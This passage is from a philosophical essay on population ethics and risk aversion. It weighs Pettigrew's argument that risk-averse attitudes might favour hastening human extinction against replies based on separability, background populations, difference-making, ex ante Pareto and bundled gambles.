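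None of these tests varies only the value of the middling future, which has a 99% chance of happening. Its 10¹¹ units equal ten wonderful years each for ten billion people. If they are spread over a billion years instead, the average year of life is worth only a hundred-millionth of a wonderful one. Raising the middling future's value to 2 × 10¹², or two hundred wonderful years each, makes preventing extinction better with exponents of 1.5, 2 and 3. A negative value would strengthen Pettigrew's conclusion. So Pettigrew needs a reason to think that the most likely future has almost no net value, or is bad.

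### Choosing on behalf of others

So far the argument applies only to donors who are risk-averse. Pettigrew extends it to everyone by arguing that a choice affecting other people should take account of their attitudes to risk. He imagines eight climbers roped together below a dangerous stretch of mountain. If the leader falls there, the whole group will be badly injured. She can't consult the others, but she knows that they all agree about the probabilities and how good each outcome would be. Five would take the risk to reach the summit, while three are risk-averse enough to prefer going down. Pettigrew thinks she should lead them down.

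Buchak proposes that when we choose on someone else's behalf, we should use that person's attitude to risk if we know it, and otherwise the most risk-avoidant attitude that is reasonable. Mogensen reports that Buchak thinks caring five times as much about the worse half of outcomes as about the better half is close to the limit of what is reasonable. That means r(1/2) = 1/6, or an exponent of about 2.6. With that exponent, the long happy future would contribute only about a million units in Pettigrew's model.

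Pettigrew finds this principle too strong. It would rule out a risk even if there were only a one-in-a-million chance that the person affected would refuse it. He also thinks a government may build nuclear power stations even if some reasonable citizens would not accept the danger. His version covers only choices that might harm someone, and it gives more risk-averse people extra weight but not a veto. Most people are risk-averse, and he expects future people to be too. He therefore thinks their combined attitude may well favour the Quiet End Foundation, even if the donor is risk-neutral.

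To illustrate how we might combine people's attitudes, Pettigrew suggests a weighted average of their risk functions. But this makes his conclusion hard to reach. In his model, preventing extinction is better if risk-neutral people have just 1% of the weight and everyone else has r(x) = x¹·⁵. Through the risk-neutral 1% alone, the long happy future contributes 10¹², which is enough to produce this result.

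Mogensen objects that Pettigrew combines people's attitudes in the wrong way. Mogensen's 2022 working paper gives the example of two people, Afryea and Beom-seok, who both have r(x) = x². They can each have a welfare of 5 for certain, or a coin toss can give one of them 11 and the other 0. Total welfare is 10 without the toss and 11 with it, however the coin lands, so Pettigrew's method favours the toss. But for each person, the toss has a risk-weighted value of only 0.25 × 11 = 2.75, so both would rather keep 5. Respect for their attitudes to risk can hardly justify overruling them both. (Pettigrew's reply to a similar objection, about the ex ante Pareto principle, belongs with the case for risk neutrality.)

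The natural alternative is to calculate each person's risk-weighted welfare first and then add the results. In the example, this favours the status quo, even though that option is certain to produce less total welfare. A utilitarian can't accept that, and utilitarian longtermists are Pettigrew's main target.

It also fails when the choice affects who will exist, as any choice about extinction does. Mogensen argues that a person has no level of welfare in outcomes where they never exist, so the formula has no value to use for them there. Counting only people who are certain to exist would leave out nearly everyone in the long-run future. Another option is to assess each person's prospects on the assumption that their population exists, then apply the formula again across the possible populations. Mogensen describes a case where this procedure lowers an option's score from 6.67 to 4.55 only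 because one outcome contains an extra person with a life worth living. Adding that person makes two different populations identical, so the procedure treats them as one, which changes where it applies the risk weighting.

In *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, a reply published in *The Monist*, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) question whether we should defer to other people's attitudes to risk at all. If those attitudes only reflect how someone likes to pursue their goals, not what is good for them, we have little reason to act on them, except perhaps as that person's legal or elected representative. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think a simpler explanation of the climbing case is that the leader shouldn't expose people to serious harm without their consent. This also explains why a doctor may perform a risky but worthwhile procedure on a consenting patient without knowing the patient's attitude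 to risk.

They add that our choices can affect which attitudes future people have. Suppose someone is deciding whether to have a child now or later. A child born now would have an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life, and would grow up to be risk-averse. A child born later would be a different person, who would certainly have a satisfactory life but would grow up to love risk. Risk aversion favours waiting and love of risk favours having a child now, so whichever the parent chooses, the resulting child's attitude favours the other choice.

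### Better ways to avoid a miserable future

These objections don't apply to a donor who is personally risk-averse. But Kowalczyk and Venkatesh argue that even for that donor, it may be better to reduce the risk of a miserable future directly, for example by working against permanent totalitarianism or factory farming. Whatever one's attitude to risk, a given reduction in the chance of a miserable future is better if it makes good or middling futures more likely than if it makes extinction more likely.

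Pettigrew's numbers support this reply. A donation to the Quiet End Foundation lowers the chance of the long miserable future by only about one in a trillion. With r(x) = x¹·⁵, moving a probability of 0.6 in a trillion directly from the miserable future to the middling one does as much good as the donation. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also doubt that a voluntary, painless end to humanity is possible. They argue that realistic attempts to hasten extinction would probably involve violence and could make a long miserable future more likely.

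Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also find an odd consequence of giving up independence. Suppose our planet and a neighbouring one have a 70% chance of both becoming utopias, worth 100 each, and a 30% chance of both becoming dystopias, worth −100 each. With r(x) = x², the prospect for either planet scores −2, which is worse than an empty planet's 0. If humanity ends now, the other planet still faces its gamble, so the total is −2. If humanity waits before ending itself, there is a 50% chance that new technology will let it prevent civilisation on the other planet too. Waiting might therefore replace a bad gamble with a certain 0, yet it scores −15.5, which is worse than ending now. This is because waiting halves the probabilities of utopia and dystopia, which cuts the weight on utopia from 0.49 to 0.12 but the weight on dystopia only from 0.51 to 0.28. They leave open whether this is a strong reason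 to reject the theory.

Buchak's own conclusions about charity are much more favourable to preventing catastrophes than Pettigrew's. She compares three kinds of programme with the same expected benefit. A steady programme, such as distributing bednets, reliably does a small amount of good. Existential insurance, such as preparing for pandemics, makes a terrible outcome less likely. An existential lottery, such as colonising Mars, makes a wonderful outcome more likely. A risk-avoidant donor should rank insurance first and the lottery last, because insurance helps where things would otherwise go worst. But a donor who strongly dislikes uncertainty about the probabilities themselves may prefer the steady programme to insurance.

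Buchak also argues that risk-avoidant donors often have reason to split their money. Suppose each of two charities is equally likely to do 1 or 2 units of good per $100, independently of the other. With r(x) = x², giving $200 to one charity scores 2.5, while giving $100 to each scores 2.625. The comparison assumes that the rest of the world contains no relevant risks. If one charity protects against a danger that already exists, giving everything to it may be better.

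Buchak and Pettigrew use the same theory, but they make different assumptions about what extinction would replace. Preventing extinction is insurance if extinction is the worst possible outcome. In Pettigrew's model, a long miserable future is far worse than extinction, and preventing extinction makes that future more likely. If its probability is moved to the middling future, preventing extinction is also better under r(x) = x¹·⁵. The gain is still only about 6 million units, compared with a billion on expected value, because most of the expected gain comes from a very unlikely happy future.

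## The case for risk neutrality and the replies to it

Few people like the idea of staking a good future on a 1% chance of a vast one, so the case for risk-neutral totalism rests on general principles that are hard to deny and that cautious views violate. Most of the arguments are against concave value, though some also apply to Buchak's theory.

### Ancient lives and distant aliens

Separability is the principle that people whom a choice doesn't affect make no difference to which option is best. Tarsney and Thomas (2022), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, define it by adding a background population Z that will exist whatever we do. X together with Z must be better than Y together with Z exactly when X is better than Y. Total welfare meets this condition because Z adds the same amount to both sides. Concave value also meets it when outcomes are certain, because f always assigns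 a higher value to a larger total, but fails it when there is risk.

Someone who uses f to choose between a sure 9 units and a 1% chance of 999 must consider B, the total welfare of lives elsewhere and in the past. They should choose the sure 9 if B is between zero and 8,990, and the gamble if B is higher. An archaeologist who found that ancient people were happier than we thought could therefore give us a reason to risk extinction, though the discovery makes nobody's life better or worse. A bad enough past also favors the gamble. If B is −1,000, both options leave the total below zero, where f is a straight line, so the gamble is better because its expected gain is 9.99 units rather than 9.

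A defender of concave value can accept that past lives affect which gambles are worth taking. If happy lives add less value when there are many others, then the number of others should matter. But this fits badly with the intuitions behind the view, because people who refuse to gamble away common-sense utopia don't first consider how well people lived in the distant past.

Another response is to count only the welfare that our actions could causally affect. Tarsney and Thomas object that this gives up the ideal of making the world as a whole better. It also creates conflicts between people with the same values. Suppose the next century will contain 10,000 units of welfare whatever we do, and people at the end of it will choose between a sure 9 units and the gamble. We count the coming century's welfare, so we want them to gamble. They count only the welfare after that point, so they will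 take the sure 9, and we have a reason to accept a loss now to stop them. Tarsney and Thomas give a similar case for average utilitarianism, the view that a world is as good as its average welfare. In their case, one agent creates a life with negative welfare instead of a neutral one, purely to change what a later agent with the same theory will do.

### When the background is large

If the background matters, its size may determine how much concave value differs from the linear view in practice. Tarsney and Thomas prove that, as the background grows, many views that violate separability converge with additive views, on which each life contributes its own separate value.

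Average utilitarianism is the clearest example. Suppose N unaffected people have average welfare c, and we add n people with average welfare w. The overall average rises by n(w − c)/(N + n). When n is tiny compared with N, adding twice as many people raises the average almost twice as much. Average utilitarianism then ranks outcomes in almost the same way as critical-level utilitarianism, which adds up the amount by which each person's welfare exceeds c. Tarsney and Thomas prove the same convergence for "variable value" views, on which extra lives add less and less value as the population grows.

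They argue that the real background is very large. About 10¹¹ humans have ever lived. They estimate 6.6 × 10¹⁷ past animals, counting only mammals since the extinction of the dinosaurs. Weighting these by lifespan and cortical neuron count still leaves about 2.3 × 10¹³. More speculatively, the whole universe is at least 154 times larger than the part we could ever reach, so if there is life elsewhere, more than 99% of it is probably beyond our influence.

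To apply this to extinction, they ask what reduction in the probability of existential catastrophe would justify lowering the average welfare of ten billion present people from 1.5 to 1. They assume that survival would bring 10¹⁷ future people with an average welfare of 2, that the initial chance of survival is one half, and that the background population has an average welfare of zero. With no background population, an average utilitarian needs a reduction of 25 percentage points, and making the future population larger barely changes this. With a background population of 10¹³, the required reduction falls to about 0.012 percentage points. With 10²⁰, it is 0.0000025 percentage points, almost exactly what critical-level utilitarianism requires. A large background population strengthens the case for preventing extinction only if future people would be better off than the background average.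 If they would be worse off, it makes their existence a loss.

These theorems rank outcomes that involve no risk. Concave value already ranks those by total welfare, so the theorems don't apply to it directly, but a similar calculation does. With no background welfare, a gain of 999 units is worth only 1.11 times as much as a gain of 9 under f. With 10⁶ units of background welfare, the larger gain is worth about 110.9 times as much, close to the 111 times it is worth on the linear view. Concavity then makes almost no difference to the comparisons of extinction with small losses, present help, better futures and terrible futures.

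This argument has several limits. It depends on the stakes being small relative to the background. A background of a million units makes f nearly linear for gains in the hundreds, but a gain of a billion is still only 1.1 times as good as a gain of ten million. To make f nearly linear for a civilisation that might fill galaxies, the background must be even larger, which probably requires that aliens exist. Also, f depends on the background's total welfare, not on the number of individuals in it, so trillions of animals whose lives were neutral on balance would not make f any closer to linear, though they would greatly change what average utilitarianism implies.

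Uncertainty about the background, which Tarsney and Thomas set aside, can also restore caution. The gamble on 999 is better than the sure 9 by only about 10⁻¹² units of value if the background is a million units, but the sure 9 is better by 0.89 if there is no background. If those are the only two possibilities, a probability of just over one in a trillion that there is no background is enough to make the sure 9 better. A substantial chance that the background total is far below zero favors the gamble, because f has its full slope there and the gamble is better by 0.99. A total that low is a serious possibility. Tarsney and Thomas think the average welfare of small wild animals is probably negative, at least if welfare consists of pleasure and pain.

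The argument also depends on the shape of the curve. Consider

V = 1 − e^(−aW),

where a is a positive number. This function is concave and bounded above, as f is. Adding B units to every outcome multiplies each term e^(−aW) by the same number, e^(−aB), so it never changes the ranking of gambles. With a = 0.5, a gain of 999 is worth 1.01 times a gain of 9 however large the known background. Even an uncertain background makes no difference if it is statistically independent of the outcomes we are choosing between. Someone with this value function can ignore ancient Egypt and distant aliens and still refuse to gamble.

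However, the function gives bad outcomes strangely extreme values. A total of −999 has a value of around −10²¹⁷, whereas making a terrible world ten times larger seems to make it only about ten times worse. We could replace the curve with a straight line below zero, as f does, but a sufficiently negative background would then put every option on the straight part and change the ranking again.

### Counting only the difference we make

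A simpler way to keep the background from mattering is to apply f to the difference one's own act makes. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the desire to make a difference* that this conflicts with benevolence, which they understand as wanting the world to be better. They measure an act's difference by comparing its outcome with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing.

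In their main example, the outcome depends on a fair coin:

| Option | World if heads | World if tails | Difference if heads | Difference if tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 20 + x | 0 | 20 + x |

For any positive x, B is better for the world. A gives an even chance of 10 or 20, while B gives an even chance of 10 or something above 20. B therefore stochastically dominates A, meaning that it gives at least as high a probability of reaching every level of goodness and a higher probability of reaching some. But someone who dislikes risk in the difference they make will prefer A if x is small enough. If they use f, they will prefer A however large x is, because A scores 0.91 and B always scores below 0.5.

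Greaves and colleagues also show how several such people can defeat their shared aims. Rio and Renzo each choose between a safe project, which saves two lives but does a small amount of harm, and a risky one, which saves either four lives or none. If both choose the risky project, exactly one will succeed, so together they are certain to save four lives. But each chooses the safe project to be surer of having helped. With f, they do so even if the harm from each safe project is as bad as losing 1.3 lives, in which case together they do 1.4 lives' worth of good instead of 4.

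This second problem is weaker evidence than the first. As Greaves and colleagues acknowledge, people who care only about the state of the world can end up with an outcome that is certainly worse than another they could have reached, if one is more risk-averse than the other. The same can happen if each expects the other to make the worse choice. But if everyone applies the same concave function to the world and agrees about the probabilities, the best combination of choices is always stable, because nobody who expects the others to do their part has a reason to do anything else. Rio and Renzo's best combination isn't stable, because each cares about their own contribution and so would choose the safe project even if they knew that the other had chosen the risky one.

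One could instead apply f to the difference that humanity as a whole makes. This avoids conflict within humanity, but it raises the question of why humanity is the right group to use. It can still violate stochastic dominance if events elsewhere in the universe are correlated with humanity's fate.

*Better difference-making views* suggests another repair, which is to order each option's outcomes from worst to best before comparing them with doing nothing. It then no longer matters which outcome goes with heads. In the coin example, B's differences become 10 and 10 + x, which correctly makes B better than A. But some versions of this idea could support risky longtermist bets even more strongly than risk neutrality does, so it is not a dependable way to defend caution.

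Greaves and colleagues conclude that wanting to make a difference is a poor guide for someone whose aim is to do good, though they don't claim it is always wrong, since it may reflect a desire for a meaningful life. Their conclusion matters for extinction because this desire is a common reason for giving to other causes. In their example, a donor called Evie prefers global health because her $1,000 might have only one chance in a trillion trillion of preventing extinction. That reason disappears if she cares about risk to the world, since humanity may go extinct whichever charity she chooses.

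In an interview with Wiblin and Harris (2018), *Philosopher Hilary Greaves on moral cluelessness, population ethics, probability within a multiverse*, Greaves said that aversion to risk about the difference one makes counts against work on extinction, while the usual kind of risk aversion, about the value in the universe, counts in favour of it. The 2022 paper qualifies the second claim, accepting that the usual kind "can go either way". This fits the earlier comparisons, in which concave value sometimes favoured present help or even extinction. Even so, the fact that a donation will probably change nothing is, by itself, a reason against it only for someone who is risk-averse about the difference they make.

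### Prospects that are better for everyone

Concave value also conflicts with ex ante Pareto, the principle that an option is better if it gives everyone affected better prospects. Suppose two people can either have 4 units of welfare each for certain or face a single coin toss that gives both of them 10 or both of them 0. The toss gives each person an expected 5 units, so it offers both better prospects if we measure prospects by expected welfare. But under f the sure thing has a value of 8/9, or 0.89, and the toss has an expected value of half of 20/21, or 0.48, so f ranks the option with worse prospects for both people higher.

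This conflict illustrates a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. Suppose that the population is fixed, that expected wellbeing measures how good each person's prospects are, and that society ranks options by the expected value of their outcomes. If society also respects ex ante Pareto, the value of an outcome must be a weighted sum of everyone's wellbeing. Treating people impartially makes the weights equal. In the two-person case, if the sure amount is 5 each, both people are indifferent between it and the toss, so the value of a total of 10 must be halfway between the values of 0 and 20. A straight line satisfies this, but the curved function f gives the sure total a value of 0.91 and the toss an expected value of 0.48.

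The most obvious assumption to question is that expected wellbeing measures a person's prospects. Perhaps each person's own good should include some aversion to risk. If we apply f to each person separately, 4 for certain is worth 0.8 and the toss 0.45, so the sure thing is better for both and the conflict disappears. But the conflict returns in other cases. Suppose that 100 people can each have 1 unit for certain, or share a 60% chance of 10 each and a 40% chance of nothing. The gamble is better for everyone if we apply f to each person, by 0.55 to 0.5, but the sure thing is much better if we apply f to their total welfare, by 0.99 to 0.60. Risk aversion about each person's own wellbeing therefore can't explain why we should be risk averse about the total.

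A better reply is that it matters whether people win and lose together. Suppose the two people could toss the coin so that exactly one of them gets 10. Each person's prospects are the same as with the shared toss, but the option's value under f is 0.91, compared with 0.48 for the shared toss. Someone who thinks that extinction is worse than the separate losses to individuals may welcome this result, because the new option guarantees that somebody will live well, while the shared toss might leave nobody who does. But egalitarians often prefer the shared toss because it leaves the two people equally well off, so their view does not support concave value here.

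Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that the same people will exist whatever happens, which is false of choices about extinction. Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber, in *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance*, prove a version for populations that vary. They rely mainly on two dominance principles, without assuming that society or individuals maximise expected utility. The first is that an option is better if its outcome is at least as good in every state of the world and better in some. The second is that an option is better if it gives people who are certain to exist better chances of high welfare, in the sense of stochastic dominance, and leaves everyone else's existence and welfare unchanged.

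In their example, Ann will exist only if a coin lands heads, and will then have a welfare of 1 whatever we do. Bob will certainly exist. One option gives him 1 if heads and 7 if tails, and the other gives him 9 if heads and 1 if tails. The second is better for Bob, since it gives him an even chance of 9 or 1 instead of 7 or 1, and it makes no difference to Ann. Yet the expected value of f is 0.77 for the first option and 0.70 for the second, because Bob's welfare adds more value when Ann doesn't exist.

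Violating the second dominance principle is harder to defend than the earlier violation. The principle does not by itself imply that we should be indifferent between people winning together and winning separately, so thinking that this difference matters is not enough reason to reject the principle. Gustafsson and colleagues' proof also relies on more technical assumptions, such as that swapping people's welfare levels makes no difference and that we can compare any two certain outcomes.

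Their theorem doesn't establish risk-neutral totalism in full. It allows us to transform each life's welfare, perhaps with a concave curve, before adding up the lives, and to count a life as good only if its welfare is above some critical level. A life twice as good might therefore be less than twice as valuable, and adding people with low positive welfare might make the world worse. But the theorem rules out applying a curve to everyone's combined welfare, so twice as many people with the same distribution of welfare must count for twice as much.

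Pettigrew replies to the Pareto objection with a case in which overriding everyone's preferences seems unavoidable. The case again involves Ann and Bob, but now both certainly exist. Ann is risk-neutral, and Bob is slightly risk-averse, with r(x) = x¹·⁴ in Buchak's theory. Under option A, Ann gets 12 if a coin lands heads and −8 if tails, while Bob gets 0. Under option B, Bob faces that gamble and Ann gets 1 for certain. Ann prefers A because it gives her an expected 2 units instead of 1. Bob also prefers A, because the gamble is worth about −0.42 to him. But B produces a higher total however the coin lands: 13 instead of 12 if heads, and −7 instead of −8 if tails.

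Any plausible theory that values outcomes by total welfare, including risk-neutral totalism, will therefore recommend B. Pettigrew attributes the conflict to Ann and Bob's different attitudes to risk. He thinks that causing the conflict doesn't by itself make those attitudes irrational. *Utilitarianism and risk* (2023) defends the underlying premise that rationality permits many attitudes to risk, from extreme aversion to a love of gambling.

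This is a good reason to doubt that ex ante Pareto holds without exception, but it doesn't cover the shared coin toss, where both people have the same attitude to risk and the sure thing produces more welfare on only one outcome of the toss. The sure thing gives a total of 8, while the toss gives 20 or 0. Both people prefer the toss, and it is also better according to risk-neutral totalism. A version of the principle restricted to people who share an attitude to risk would avoid Pettigrew's case and still count against f.

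### Many gambles at once

The last argument for risk neutrality concerns the long run. Stefánsson, in *Longtermism and social risk-taking*, imagines a physician whose treatment is equally likely to lower a patient's wellbeing by 1 unit or raise it by 2. Under Buchak's theory with r(x) = x², treating one patient scores −0.25, so a risk-averse physician refuses. Treating three patients, with independent outcomes, scores about 0.09 as a bundle, so the same physician accepts. With a hundred patients, the expected gain is 50 units and the chance of an overall loss is only 0.04%. A planner who looks far ahead and expects many such choices should therefore accept more risks than one who considers each choice separately.

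Stefánsson notes that this requires the planner to commit to the whole series. Someone who decides afresh each time will refuse every gamble and miss the benefits of the series. The gambles must also be sufficiently independent, and their harms must be limited. As an example of what can go wrong, Stefánsson cites Sweden's opening of its schools to private providers in the 1990s. He reports that most experts now consider the reform harmful, but the companies that profit from it have helped to keep it in place.

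A second version of the argument doesn't require any commitment. Suppose a planner expects society to have about 100 units of wellbeing, but thinks the total could be as low as −5 or as high as 205. In Stefánsson's model, adding one of the small gambles raises the risk-weighted value of this future from 62.03 to 62.27. If the planner were certain of 100 units, adding the gamble would lower the value from 100 to 99.75. So if background welfare is uncertain, Buchak's theory also makes a choice depend on welfare it doesn't affect, and the theory avoids the separability objection only if that welfare is known.

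Stefánsson's argument concerns risk weighting and a special aversion to losses, not concave value. Under f, one of these gambles is worth taking if total welfare is above 3, so bundling makes little difference. The argument is a bigger problem for the exponential function. With a = 0.5, a planner using that function rejects a single gamble and any number of independent ones, including the hundred that almost certainly produce a large gain. A smaller a only moves the problem to larger stakes. With a = 0.005, the planner rejects every bundle of gambles between losing 100 and gaining 200. The feature that makes the background irrelevant also prevents bundling from making a rejected gamble acceptable.

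None of this supports risking extinction. After losing a small gamble, society can still take the next one, so gains and losses can average out, but extinction rules out any further gambles. A hundred independent 1% risks of extinction leave only a 37% chance of survival, however good the other outcomes are. Stefánsson says that his arguments don't apply to such risks. He adds that a planner who expects many favourable gambles later has more to lose from extinction, and should try harder to avoid it, than one who considers only the near future.

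Repetition can make risk neutrality look worse. Suppose humanity starts with W = 9 and can repeatedly accept a 1% chance of extinction in exchange for a 2% increase in total welfare if it survives. Each gamble raises expected welfare by about 1%, so a risk-neutral totalist should accept all of them. After a thousand gambles, expected welfare is about 17,000 times higher, but humanity has a 1 in 23,000 chance of still existing. Someone who uses f should refuse the first gamble, because it would lower expected value from 0.9 to 0.893.
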